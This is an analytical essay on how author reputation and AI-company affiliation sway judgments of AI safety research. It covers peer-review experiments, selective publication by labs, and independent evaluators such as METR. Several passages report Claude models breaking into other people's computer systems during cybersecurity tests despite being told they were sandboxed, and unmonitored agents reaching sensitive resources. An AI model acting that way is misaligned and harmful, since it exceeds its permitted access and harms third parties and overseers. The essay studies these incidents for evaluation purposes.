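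Readers may not benefit from editors seeing authors' names if an editor is wrong about a group's average. Heesen adds an editor who underrates women by a fixed amount and tries 32 combinations of assumptions. In one case, the journal would accept 0.7 per cent of papers if its editor never saw names. Showing the names then leaves readers worse off only if the acceptance rate for men is at least 2.7 percentage points higher than for women, an enormous bias at such a selective journal. In another case, the journal would accept 23 per cent of papers without names, and a fairly mild gap of 2.2 points is enough to leave readers worse off. Heesen concludes that there is no general answer to whether readers gain when editors see names.

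A grantmaker who has worked with an applicant is in a similar position to Heesen's editor and may well choose better as a result. But in Heesen's model, the editor knows the average quality of each acquaintance's work perfectly, whereas real acquaintance brings friendship and shared opinions along with knowledge. A few conversations at a conference probably don't tell a funder the average quality of someone's research.

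### Whether accurate use is fair to newcomers

Heesen still recommends hiding names from editors, on grounds of fairness. He appeals to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as giving a speaker less credence than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity. An editor can disadvantage strangers without being prejudiced against them as a group, so Heesen has to argue for a wider version. He argues that an editor will reject papers from a strong author she doesn't know that she would have accepted from an acquaintance, and that she could avoid this by not looking at the names. He is inclined to count bias based on an author's institution as an injustice too, but leaves the argument for later work.

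Judging a paper by its author's affiliation can be unjust even when affiliation is accurate evidence of quality, because an author with the wrong affiliation is at a disadvantage with every submission. Noisy anonymous reviewing also rejects good papers, and those authors have as much reason to be disappointed. But its errors fall more or less at random, so a good author who keeps submitting will eventually have a paper accepted.

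Hiding names doesn't necessarily help newcomers. In Heesen's model, if the journal keeps the same bar for acceptance, hiding names changes acceptance rates only for authors the editor knows. If the journal fills a fixed number of places, the bar drops and more authors the editor doesn't know are accepted. Grant programmes usually have a fixed budget, so AI safety funding is probably closer to the second case.

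### Extra credit as a reward for reliability

Strevens argues that the Matthew effect allocates credit fairly, although Merton and many of the eminent scientists who benefit from it regard it as a misallocation. As Heesen (2016) summarises the argument in *Academic superstars*, a star's name makes a paper more trustworthy, and the star earns the additional recognition by providing that trust.

For example, suppose two teams independently announce the same way of detecting when a model is lying. Ninety per cent of the first team's past results have held up, compared with 60 per cent of the second team's. A developer can reasonably start building on the first team's paper at once, but should wait for a replication of the second team's. The first team's paper is therefore more useful to the developer, even if the two papers match word for word.

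The argument works only when the name gives readers information they didn't already have. The committee that rejected Lord Rayleigh's anonymous paper learned something relevant when it found out who had written it. A 1996 case, also in The MIT Press Reader, is harder to defend. Two hours after a committee of British experts refused the chemist Harold Kroto a grant, he won a share of the Nobel Prize, and the committee reversed its decision. His proposal hadn't changed, and the prize was for the discovery of fullerenes, which experts judging his application presumably knew about. They learned from the prize that a Swedish committee thought highly of the discovery, which is some evidence, but it hardly seems enough to turn a refusal into a grant.

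Screening off also limits how long the extra credit should last. Once other people have replicated both teams' results, the first team's reputation no longer makes its paper more trustworthy. The team may deserve thanks because its reputation let developers start sooner, but that doesn't obviously justify decades of extra citations. Vouching for a result is also different from finding it. Haldane's name may well have made readers trust the rice experiments he did with Roy, but that is no reason to give Roy less credit for them.

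Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, had already objected to Merton's milder claim that the Matthew effect is "functional" for science. She pointed out that the people who lose credit are often marginal figures with no disciples to protest for them. Merton had even suggested that little-known scientists could get their ideas heard by passing them to famous colleagues, who would publish them with or without giving credit. Rossiter called this advice cynical and said it could only lower the morale of postdoctoral researchers. Strevens could answer that credit for real reliability isn't misallocated, but that answer works only if fame tracks reliability.

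### Competent or lucky

Heesen doubts that anyone can know this. In one of his simple models, every scientist attempts the same number of experiments, good scientists succeed more often than average ones, and the stars are those whose experiments all work. Suppose each scientist attempts five experiments, the chance of success in each is 80 per cent for good scientists and 50 per cent for average ones, and one scientist in a hundred is good. A good scientist then has a 33 per cent chance of becoming a star, and an average one 3 per cent. But there are 99 average scientists for every good one, so only about 10 per cent of the stars are good. Heesen proves that this share can be as small as you like if good scientists are rare enough.

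He takes this to show that a record of success doesn't settle how much to trust someone. That's true, but the record is still evidence. A star in this example is ten times as likely to be good as a scientist picked at random. The practical advantage is small, since the star's next experiment has a 53 per cent chance of working, against 50 per cent for a random scientist's. Longer records are much more informative. If it took twenty successes in a row to become a star, 99 per cent of stars would be good.

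This calculation only works if the successes are independent, and in real careers they usually aren't. An early success brings money and better colleagues, which make the next success more likely whether the scientist was good or just lucky. Many AI safety researchers also have short track records, so a reader often has to rely on two or three papers and an employer's name.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in fame. Heesen models academics who prefer to read whichever papers score best on the criteria they care about, and shows that readership can grow exponentially with quality. With two criteria and a large community that includes papers with every combination of scores, a paper that scores 5 on both should get at least sixteen times as many readers as one that scores 1 on both. A huge gap in attention therefore doesn't prove that something other than ability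 is at work, and Heesen criticises studies that infer this from models in which citations rise linearly with competence.

Fame can even arise without any difference in merit. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) model scientists who each credit whoever they believe made a discovery first. Prestige can then build up among well-connected scientists even if nobody is biased or more skilled. One of their historical examples is the checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which is usually associated with Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had developed a more general version in his dissertation about twenty years earlier and published it one issue before Schelling in the same journal. Rubin and Schneider are responding to a different paper by Strevens, on why science rewards whoever is first, but their example also counts against treating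 fame as a measure of achievement.

More worryingly, cutting corners may help people become famous. Bright (2017), in *On fraud*, places Strevens in a tradition that sees scientists' pursuit of credit as mostly good for science, and notes that many sociologists blame it for fraud. Heesen (2024), in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*, simulates careers in which dishonest or sloppy papers bring more credit but are more likely to be exposed. This makes cheats' careers more variable, so cheats are overrepresented at both the bottom and the top. Across more than a hundred million simulated careers, the most successful cheat earned 458 units of credit, compared with 302 for the most successful honest scientist. When an unexposed dishonest paper earned only 10 per cent more credit than an honest one, the most successful cheat still reached 328.

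These figures depend on parameters that Heesen chose, and the empirical evidence is thin. He cites a survey of exposed frauds, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, in which the culprits were typically either eminent or publishing with eminent colleagues. But frauds by famous scientists may be more likely to come to light. He warns against suspecting anyone of misconduct without specific evidence. Still, the mechanism requires only that cheating makes careers more variable, and the successful cheats in the simulation are those who mostly escaped exposure. Track records should therefore be most trustworthy in the parts of AI safety where other teams rerun the experiments.

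Heesen concludes that it is impossible to find out whether most stars are competent or lucky. He argues that comparing their next papers with those of obscure scientists won't help, because the only way to measure a paper's value is to ask other academics, and the Matthew effect sways their judgments. This seems too strong, since judges can score papers without seeing the names, as the TASTE raters did with proposals, and researchers can check some results without asking for anyone's opinion. Researchers can also look for luck unrelated to talent. Bad weather during a telescope session can ruin a project however able the astronomer is, so *Searching for Superstars* uses the weather to test whether a lucky break has lasting effects on astronomers' publications and citations.

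### Whether accurate use is good for the field

Choosing papers by the best estimate of each one's quality may not produce the best set of papers. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove that even impartial editorial procedures put less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage. An editor who knows her own programme better than its rivals will favour it for the same statistical reason that she favours authors she knows, even if the rivals' work is just as good. A field whose main funder comes from one school of thought could narrow this way without anyone intending it.

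The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations in which this kind of narrowing does harm. When every scientist quickly hears about everyone else's results, a misleading early finding can lead the whole community to abandon the better theory. Funding a variety of approaches makes this less likely. The simulations model simplified agents, not real funders, but the risk matters more in alignment than in most sciences because correction may come too late.

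The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that science needs star scientists because their authority maintains enough consensus for work to accumulate. Heesen replies that in communities of up to about a hundred people, members can learn whom to trust without stars, although combining results from many such communities would be harder.

Relying on names also limits what a funder can learn about unknown authors. With the averages from the first example and n = 3, a funder who requires an estimate of 0.5 will accept a lab proposal with a review score of 0.5 but will require a score of 2 from an unknown author. Few unknown authors will score that high. If their true average is 0.4 instead of 0, those who are funded will tend to outperform the funder's estimates. A funder who tracks results could correct the mistake, but would have few cases to learn from.

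## What working at an AI company changes besides reputation

A lab's papers may be better on average than outsiders', but we can't tell why from the average alone. An AI company hires selectively and gives its researchers computing power, engineers and models that nobody else can use. It also has staff who publicise the results, and it sells the product being studied. Some of these improve the work, while others only change how many people read it or how good it looks.

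| What the company adds | What it mainly raises | How to treat it when judging a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Selective hiring | Quality | Count it before reading, and less afterwards |
| Computing power | Quality | Count the larger experiment, not the budget |
| Unreleased models and internal data | Importance of the question | Judge the method separately |
| Engineering support | Quality and polish | Count the reliability, ignore the polish |
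| Publicity staff | Attention | Ignore it |
| Commercial interest | Apparent quality, through selection | Be more careful with claims that help the company |

AI companies pay enough to be selective about whom they hire. The average computer science PhD student gets roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Selective hiring probably does raise the average quality of the work, but a company may also pick people who share its views about which problems matter, and those people will tend to make the same mistakes.

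The benefit of a lab's computing power already shows in its paper's results. If a lab trains a model five times and an outsider can afford to train it only once, the lab's average result has less than half the random error, so readers should trust it more. Giving the lab further credit for its large budget would count the same advantage twice. A funder judging the researcher rather than the paper should ask how much of the result anyone could have got with the same machines. An outsider who found a clear effect in one inexpensive run may be the better researcher to fund.

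One indirect benefit of publicity is that more readers have a chance to spot mistakes. A famous paper that has survived two years of attempts to find flaws in it deserves some credit, but only if those readers had the means to check it.

### Experiments that only the company can run

Anyone can send prompts to a released model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), outsiders can also retrain it and study its internal workings. Company staff may have unreleased models, snapshots from the middle of training, and versions without the usual safeguards. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list four kinds of data that companies keep to themselves: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. They think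 this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify safety claims.

A researcher might want to know whether penalising a frontier model for lying makes it honest or just makes it lie more carefully. The direct test is to repeat part of the model's training with and without the penalty and compare the results. An outsider can do this with a small open model, but won't know whether the answer holds for the frontier model. Working at a lab doesn't guarantee the access needed to test the frontier model, since some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

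Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is an example of research that nobody else could have done. It covers four cases in which Claude models got into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

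The work is important because only Anthropic has the transcripts. Its quality is a separate question, and the evidence on that is mixed. The second search found all four known cases again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a method that catches them might miss cases that look different. Claude read the flagged transcripts, and it might share some blind spots with the models under investigation.

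A result that only one company could produce feels authoritative, so readers can easily mistake exclusive access for strong evidence. One way to avoid this is to ask whether the evidence would be convincing if an unknown researcher had used the same method on an open model. If it wouldn't, exclusive access doesn't make it stronger. Exclusive access does make the author's reputation and the company's commercial interest matter more, because outsiders can't check the result independently.

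### What gets cleared for publication

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's clearance process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". People who expect a paper to be blocked see little point in starting it.

OpenAI's economists have had a similar dispute. WIRED reported in 2025 that Tom Cunningham had left, alleging that the company's economic research was drifting into advocacy for AI. Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, had also complained about restrictions on research when he left in October 2024. According to Gizmodo, the head of the economic team, Aaron Chatterji, reports to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who is known for damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

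OpenAI denies suppressing research. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, spokesperson Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team does rigorous analysis. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", so people expect it to build solutions as well.

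Neither answer really addresses the complaint. A company can do more research than before and still hold back the parts it dislikes, and Kwon's argument could be used to delay a paper on a problem until there is a solution. However, the complaints come from a few people who left one company, and Cunningham's concerned economics. They are decent evidence that OpenAI has filtered some findings, but little evidence of how strongly it filters alignment papers, or whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind do the same.

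### How sound papers can add up to a misleading record

Suppose a company's researchers run 40 sound studies of its safety methods, and half make the methods look good. The company approves 90 per cent of the favourable papers for publication and 30 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so it publishes 18 favourable papers and 6 unfavourable ones. The published record is then 75 per cent favourable, although only 50 per cent of the studies were. Checking the 24 papers for errors would not reveal this bias, because each study is sound.

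Only the ratio between the two clearance rates matters. If r is the rate for favourable papers divided by the rate for unfavourable ones, then

true odds of a favourable result = published odds ÷ r.

In the example the published odds are 3 to 1 and r is 3, so the true odds are even. The same published record is compatible with very different truths:

| Clearance ratio (r) | Published record | True share of favourable results |
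|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 75% favourable | 75% |
| 2 | 75% favourable | 60% |
| 3 | 75% favourable | 50% |
| 9 | 75% favourable | 25% |

Outsiders don't know r, and counting rejected drafts wouldn't reveal the whole problem. If researchers expect trouble and never start half of the unfavourable studies, only 3 unfavourable papers come out and the published record becomes 86 per cent favourable. An auditor who read every finished study, published or not, would find 20 favourable and 10 unfavourable, which still overstates the favourable share.

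Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That is reasonable, but a paper showing how a safeguard fails often also shows how to get past it, while a paper showing that the safeguard works is usually harmless. So even a company with good motives that withheld only dangerous details would publish a record that makes its safeguards look better than they are.

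Companies also influence the research record by choosing which topics to study. Strauss and colleagues compared safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only academics were still working on ethics and bias. High-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial uses made up just 4 per cent of the corporate papers, but only 6 per cent of the academic ones, so corporate caution can't be the main reason these subjects get so little attention.

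It isn't obvious which findings an AI company would want to hide, because alarming ones aren't always against its interest. Transformer argues that AI companies, unlike the tobacco industry, often advertise the danger of their products and then present themselves as the people to trust to build them safely. Such a company might gladly publish a paper showing that its new model is frighteningly capable, but be slower to publish one showing that its staff had misconfigured a test.

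### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Company researchers can reply that they publish plenty of findings that embarrass their employer. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the cybersecurity incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company could have blamed only the misconfigured test.

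Another is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off, and it gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes further admissions, including that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that unmonitored agents had had access to sensitive resources.

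Anthropic's disclosure of the contractor chats seems to be stronger evidence of candour than its disclosure of the break-ins. Anthropic had to tell the victims of the break-ins anyway, and the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model, so silence would have been risky. Outsiders seem less likely to have learned about the filters on their own.

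Disclosures like these rule out the crudest complaint, that companies publish only good news, but we can't work out r from them. The imaginary company above published six unfavourable papers, any of which a defender could have cited, but withheld fourteen others. To learn more, somebody outside the company has to see what it doesn't publish.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has done some of this. In its misalignment section, the August report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The argument rests on a chain of claims: the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour unnoticed, and safeguards would probably stop several other kinds of misalignment from causing catastrophe.

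In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, including passages Anthropic had cut from the public one, but no other internal material. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after getting the company's comments.

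Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

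The difference over grounds matters because the grounds determine how long the conclusion will hold. If the models are safe because training made them trustworthy, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if they are safe because they can't yet do much damage, that reason no longer applies once they can. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

The withheld examples also allow a rare direct comparison of a lab's public and private evidence, and here the private evidence was less flattering. This is one case, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out.

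METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed judgment on a different section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed with the section's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

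Since October, METR has had far better access. Six of its employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Using this access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

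The better access hasn't let readers see much more of the evidence. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping rival developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

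### How independent METR is

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's reputation instead of Anthropic's, and METR isn't a complete outsider. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving when Transformer's article appeared.

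Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The argument rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, which also hosts lab staff and supplied some of the TASTE raters. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

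Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Friendship is harder to rule out because the field is small, and the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked at a company that builds them.

METR's published reviews don't seem written to please Anthropic, since they pointed out the miscounted survey answer and said that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But the October review was subject to a company veto, and the public never sees a vetoed review, so the published ones could be a filtered sample too. For its November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether this affected its findings, which makes that kind of filtering easier to see.

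Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other people can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. The November assessment falls short of that standard because Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

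## How showing the author's name changes a reviewer's verdict

Readers who can't check a lab's evidence have to decide how much to trust its name. Researchers have measured how much a name alone changes a verdict by showing different reviewers the same work under different names or no name. The estimates range from no detectable effect to a near tripling of a paper's chance of rejection.

### Why random assignment matters

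Acceptance rates alone can't show whether reviewers favour famous names. Between 1948 and 1956 *The Physical Review* accepted 91 per cent of papers by physicists in the leading departments and 72 per cent of papers from other universities. Snodgrass reports in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, a survey of the literature, that the sociologists who compiled these figures thought the gap could mean either that referees favoured the leading departments or that those departments wrote better papers.

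While the psychologist Robert Rosenthal was at the University of North Dakota, he couldn't get 15 to 20 of his articles into mainstream psychology journals. After he had been at Harvard for a few years, mainstream journals had published most of them. He suspected that his affiliation had something to do with it, but admitted that he couldn't rule out other explanations. He may have revised the articles, for instance, or the field may have come to accept his views.

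In the earlier equation, the gap between verdicts on lab papers and outsiders' papers is b + ad, where b is status bias and ad is the part due to a difference in quality. If two groups of reviewers read the same paper under different names, quality doesn't differ, so ad is zero. The experimenters also have to assign reviewers to the two names at random. Otherwise a famous author's admirers might volunteer to review the version with that author's name, and the comparison would partly measure how the reviewers differ.

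Conferences can't easily put false names on real submissions, so some experiments instead randomly assign reviewers to single-blind review, where they see the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves, or double-blind review, where the authors' names are hidden too. If seeing the names raises the scores of company papers more than those of other papers, the difference estimates bias towards companies. This evidence is weaker than that from an experiment with false names, because company papers differ from the rest in more than their names.

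The experiments measure the whole effect of the name, including any part that a careful reader could defend, so neither design shows that reviewers are being unreasonable.

### A Nobel laureate and his junior co-author

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua had written together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so the affiliation was the same whichever name appeared. They hadn't posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't identify them by searching for the title.

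The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith, some named Inoua, and most named no author. Among people who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named no author, and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Smith's name made people more willing to review, but Inoua's didn't measurably discourage them, since the gap between the last two figures could easily be chance.

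Huber and colleagues compared verdicts only among reviewers whose invitation had named no author, because they had agreed to review without knowing whose paper it was. The manuscript they then received named one of the two authors or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |
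| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua (junior) | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name on the paper, 21 per cent recommended accepting it without changes, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw Inoua's name or no name.

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the manuscript, including whether it was well organised and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's version got higher ratings on all six. This is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. A laureate's record might reassure reviewers about analysis they can't see, but they can judge the tables for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises people's ratings of everything else. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, since he would never learn who they were.

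The 43-point gap in rejections between the two names has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 30 to 55 points, so chance differences in who reviewed the paper can't explain it. But all 313 reviewers read the same paper, and adding reviewers wouldn't have shown how much names matter for other papers. Verdicts on this paper may have been unusually easy to influence, because reviewers who saw no name were split almost evenly on whether to reject it. A Nobel laureate is also about as famous as an academic can be, and many reviewers probably knew Smith's earlier work.

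The study also has two smaller weaknesses. The reviewers had consented to take part in a study, without knowing what it was testing, and Smith and Inoua are two of its authors. It isn't obvious how either could have produced such a large gap.

Reviewers who knew from the invitation that the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly, and his disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Junior authors may therefore lose less in ordinary single-blind review than the 65 per cent figure suggests, perhaps because some of the harshest reviewers decline the invitation.

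### Company papers at a computer science conference

The closest test of how a lab's brand affects reviewers took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. They assigned each of 500 papers to four reviewers, two from each group, although 47 papers received only three reviews.

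Tomkins and colleagues estimated how much a famous author, a top university or a top company multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review from someone who could see the names. They adjusted for quality using the scores of reviewers who couldn't. They counted a paper as coming from a top company if any of its authors worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Top universities were the 50 highest-ranked in computer science, and famous authors had at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications in total.

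| Feature | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | Same effect as a rise in blind score of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 0.92 standard deviations |
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| Top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 0.57 standard deviations |

The company multiplier would raise a 25 per cent chance of a positive review to 41 per cent. Reviewers who saw names gave about the same average score as those who didn't, so if the estimates are right, seeing names also led them to give fewer positive reviews to papers without a prestigious name.

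Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. WSDM reviewers bid for papers beforehand. Those who saw names bid for about 20 on average, compared with 25 for those who didn't, and slightly favoured papers from top companies and universities.

The company estimate is probably too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that the blind scores are a noisy measure of quality. If company papers really are better, adjusting for these scores removes only part of the difference in quality, and the test counts the rest as bias. In their simulations, a test like the one used at WSDM could report bias at least half the time when there was none, though it was designed to do so at most 5 per cent of the time.

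A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.38, so by the earlier formula the average of two blind reviews deserves a weight w of about 0.55. If company papers are truly better by d standard deviations of the blind score, the test will report a bias of

d × (1 − w)/w, or about 0.82d,

even when reviewers ignore names. To produce the whole company effect of 0.92 this way, company papers would have to be better by about 1.1 standard deviations. Companies with huge records of real searches may well write better papers about web search, but that would be a very large gap. Noise has therefore probably inflated the company effect without creating all of it. The other two effects are more doubtful, since a true difference of 0.7 or 0.75 standard deviations would be enough to explain them.

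Stelmakh and colleagues also object that the conference didn't assign reviewers to papers at random. A reviewer who could see names might bid for a paper because of its authors, while a blind reviewer could bid only because of the topic. They argue only that this test can't reliably establish the bias, not that the bias is absent. The experiment may also have made the effect look smaller, because the PDFs had no names on them and reviewers in the single-blind group saw the names only in the reviewing system.

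The comparison between WSDM and frontier labs is fairly good. Google and Facebook's parent company now build large AI models, and the WSDM reviewers were computer scientists reading technical papers. A company's name on a paper suggested access to data that outsiders lacked, much as a lab's name now suggests access to unreleased models. But AI safety readers often have strong opinions about particular labs. Some distrust any reassuring result from a company about its own product, so a lab's name could lower their ratings of such a paper and raise their ratings of others.

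### Surgeons, economists and psychologists

Kanu Okike, an orthopaedics researcher, and his colleagues invented a study about communication and safety during surgery, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and had a journal send it to reviewers. Okike gives the main results in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). The 62 reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance 19 percentage points more often than the 57 who didn't. They also rated the methods, the results and most other aspects about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

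Okike's team had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript. Both groups found fewer than one on average, so the reviewers who gave the methods higher marks were no better at spotting errors. Okike cautioned that the reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues.

No version of the manuscript listed unknown authors, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers judge obscure authors more harshly. The journal had also told potential reviewers that a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). Some reviewers may therefore have been on their guard.

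*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports a much larger experiment, covering 1,498 papers. For two years, the *American Economic Review* removed the author's name from every other paper it received. Referees were more critical when they didn't know the author, and the journal accepted fewer papers. Removing names made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, or at colleges and low-ranked universities. It mainly hurt the authors in between, whose acceptance rate fell by more than 7 percentage points in some groups. Authors outside academia also did worse when their names were removed.

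This is evidence against the idea that the most prestigious authors gain the most from their names. Snodgrass suggests that names matter most for borderline papers, where editors have to use their judgment. Papers from a top department may be good enough to be accepted anyway, although Blank's results don't establish that. An assistant blinded the papers by removing the author's name from the title page, but referees could sometimes guess the author from the references, which would make the measured effect of names too small.

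Peters and Ceci (1982) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, they took 12 published articles by psychologists in prestigious American departments and replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They then sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

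The paper appeared with 55 commentaries and is open to several criticisms. The main one is that Peters and Ceci had no control group, since nobody resubmitted the articles under their original authors' names. The journals rejected about 80 per cent of submissions, so many of the articles might have been rejected anyway. Published articles may also have been lucky with their first referees, and a second set would often be less favourable whoever the authors were.

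Whether eight rejections out of nine is surprising therefore depends on how consistent the journals were. If a published article had an 80 per cent chance of rejection on a second attempt, at least eight of the nine would be rejected 44 per cent of the time. If the chance was 50 per cent, as it was for accepted papers in the NeurIPS experiments, this would happen only 2 per cent of the time. The psychology journals may have been less consistent than NeurIPS. Tomkins and colleagues mention a study of neuroscience journals whose reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance. Peters and Ceci's result is good evidence that reviewing was unreliable, but weak evidence that the invented names caused the rejections.

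### Experiments that found little or no bias

The largest survey experiment, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, eLife, 2021), found that an author's affiliation had almost no effect on how scientists rated an abstract. The researchers asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own discipline. They randomly attributed the same text to a high-status American university, a lower-status American one, or a lower-status one abroad.

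Participants rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, giving a combined score from 4 to 20. Averaged across the disciplines, any effect of the affiliation was probably smaller than 0.3 points (99 per cent interval). Participants also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a talk at a selective conference. Only two of 36 comparisons within individual disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of these was the reverse of a prestige bias, with political scientists less likely to choose an abstract for a talk if it came from the high-status university.

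Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result, because participants who passed a check that they had noticed the manipulation gave much the same ratings. But Nielsen and colleagues note that the ratings had no consequences, and that bias might be larger when reviewers have something at stake. Participants were also asked to read the abstract carefully, so the experiment couldn't detect whether people ignore work from obscure places altogether, which may be a bigger problem for an unknown researcher who posts a paper online.

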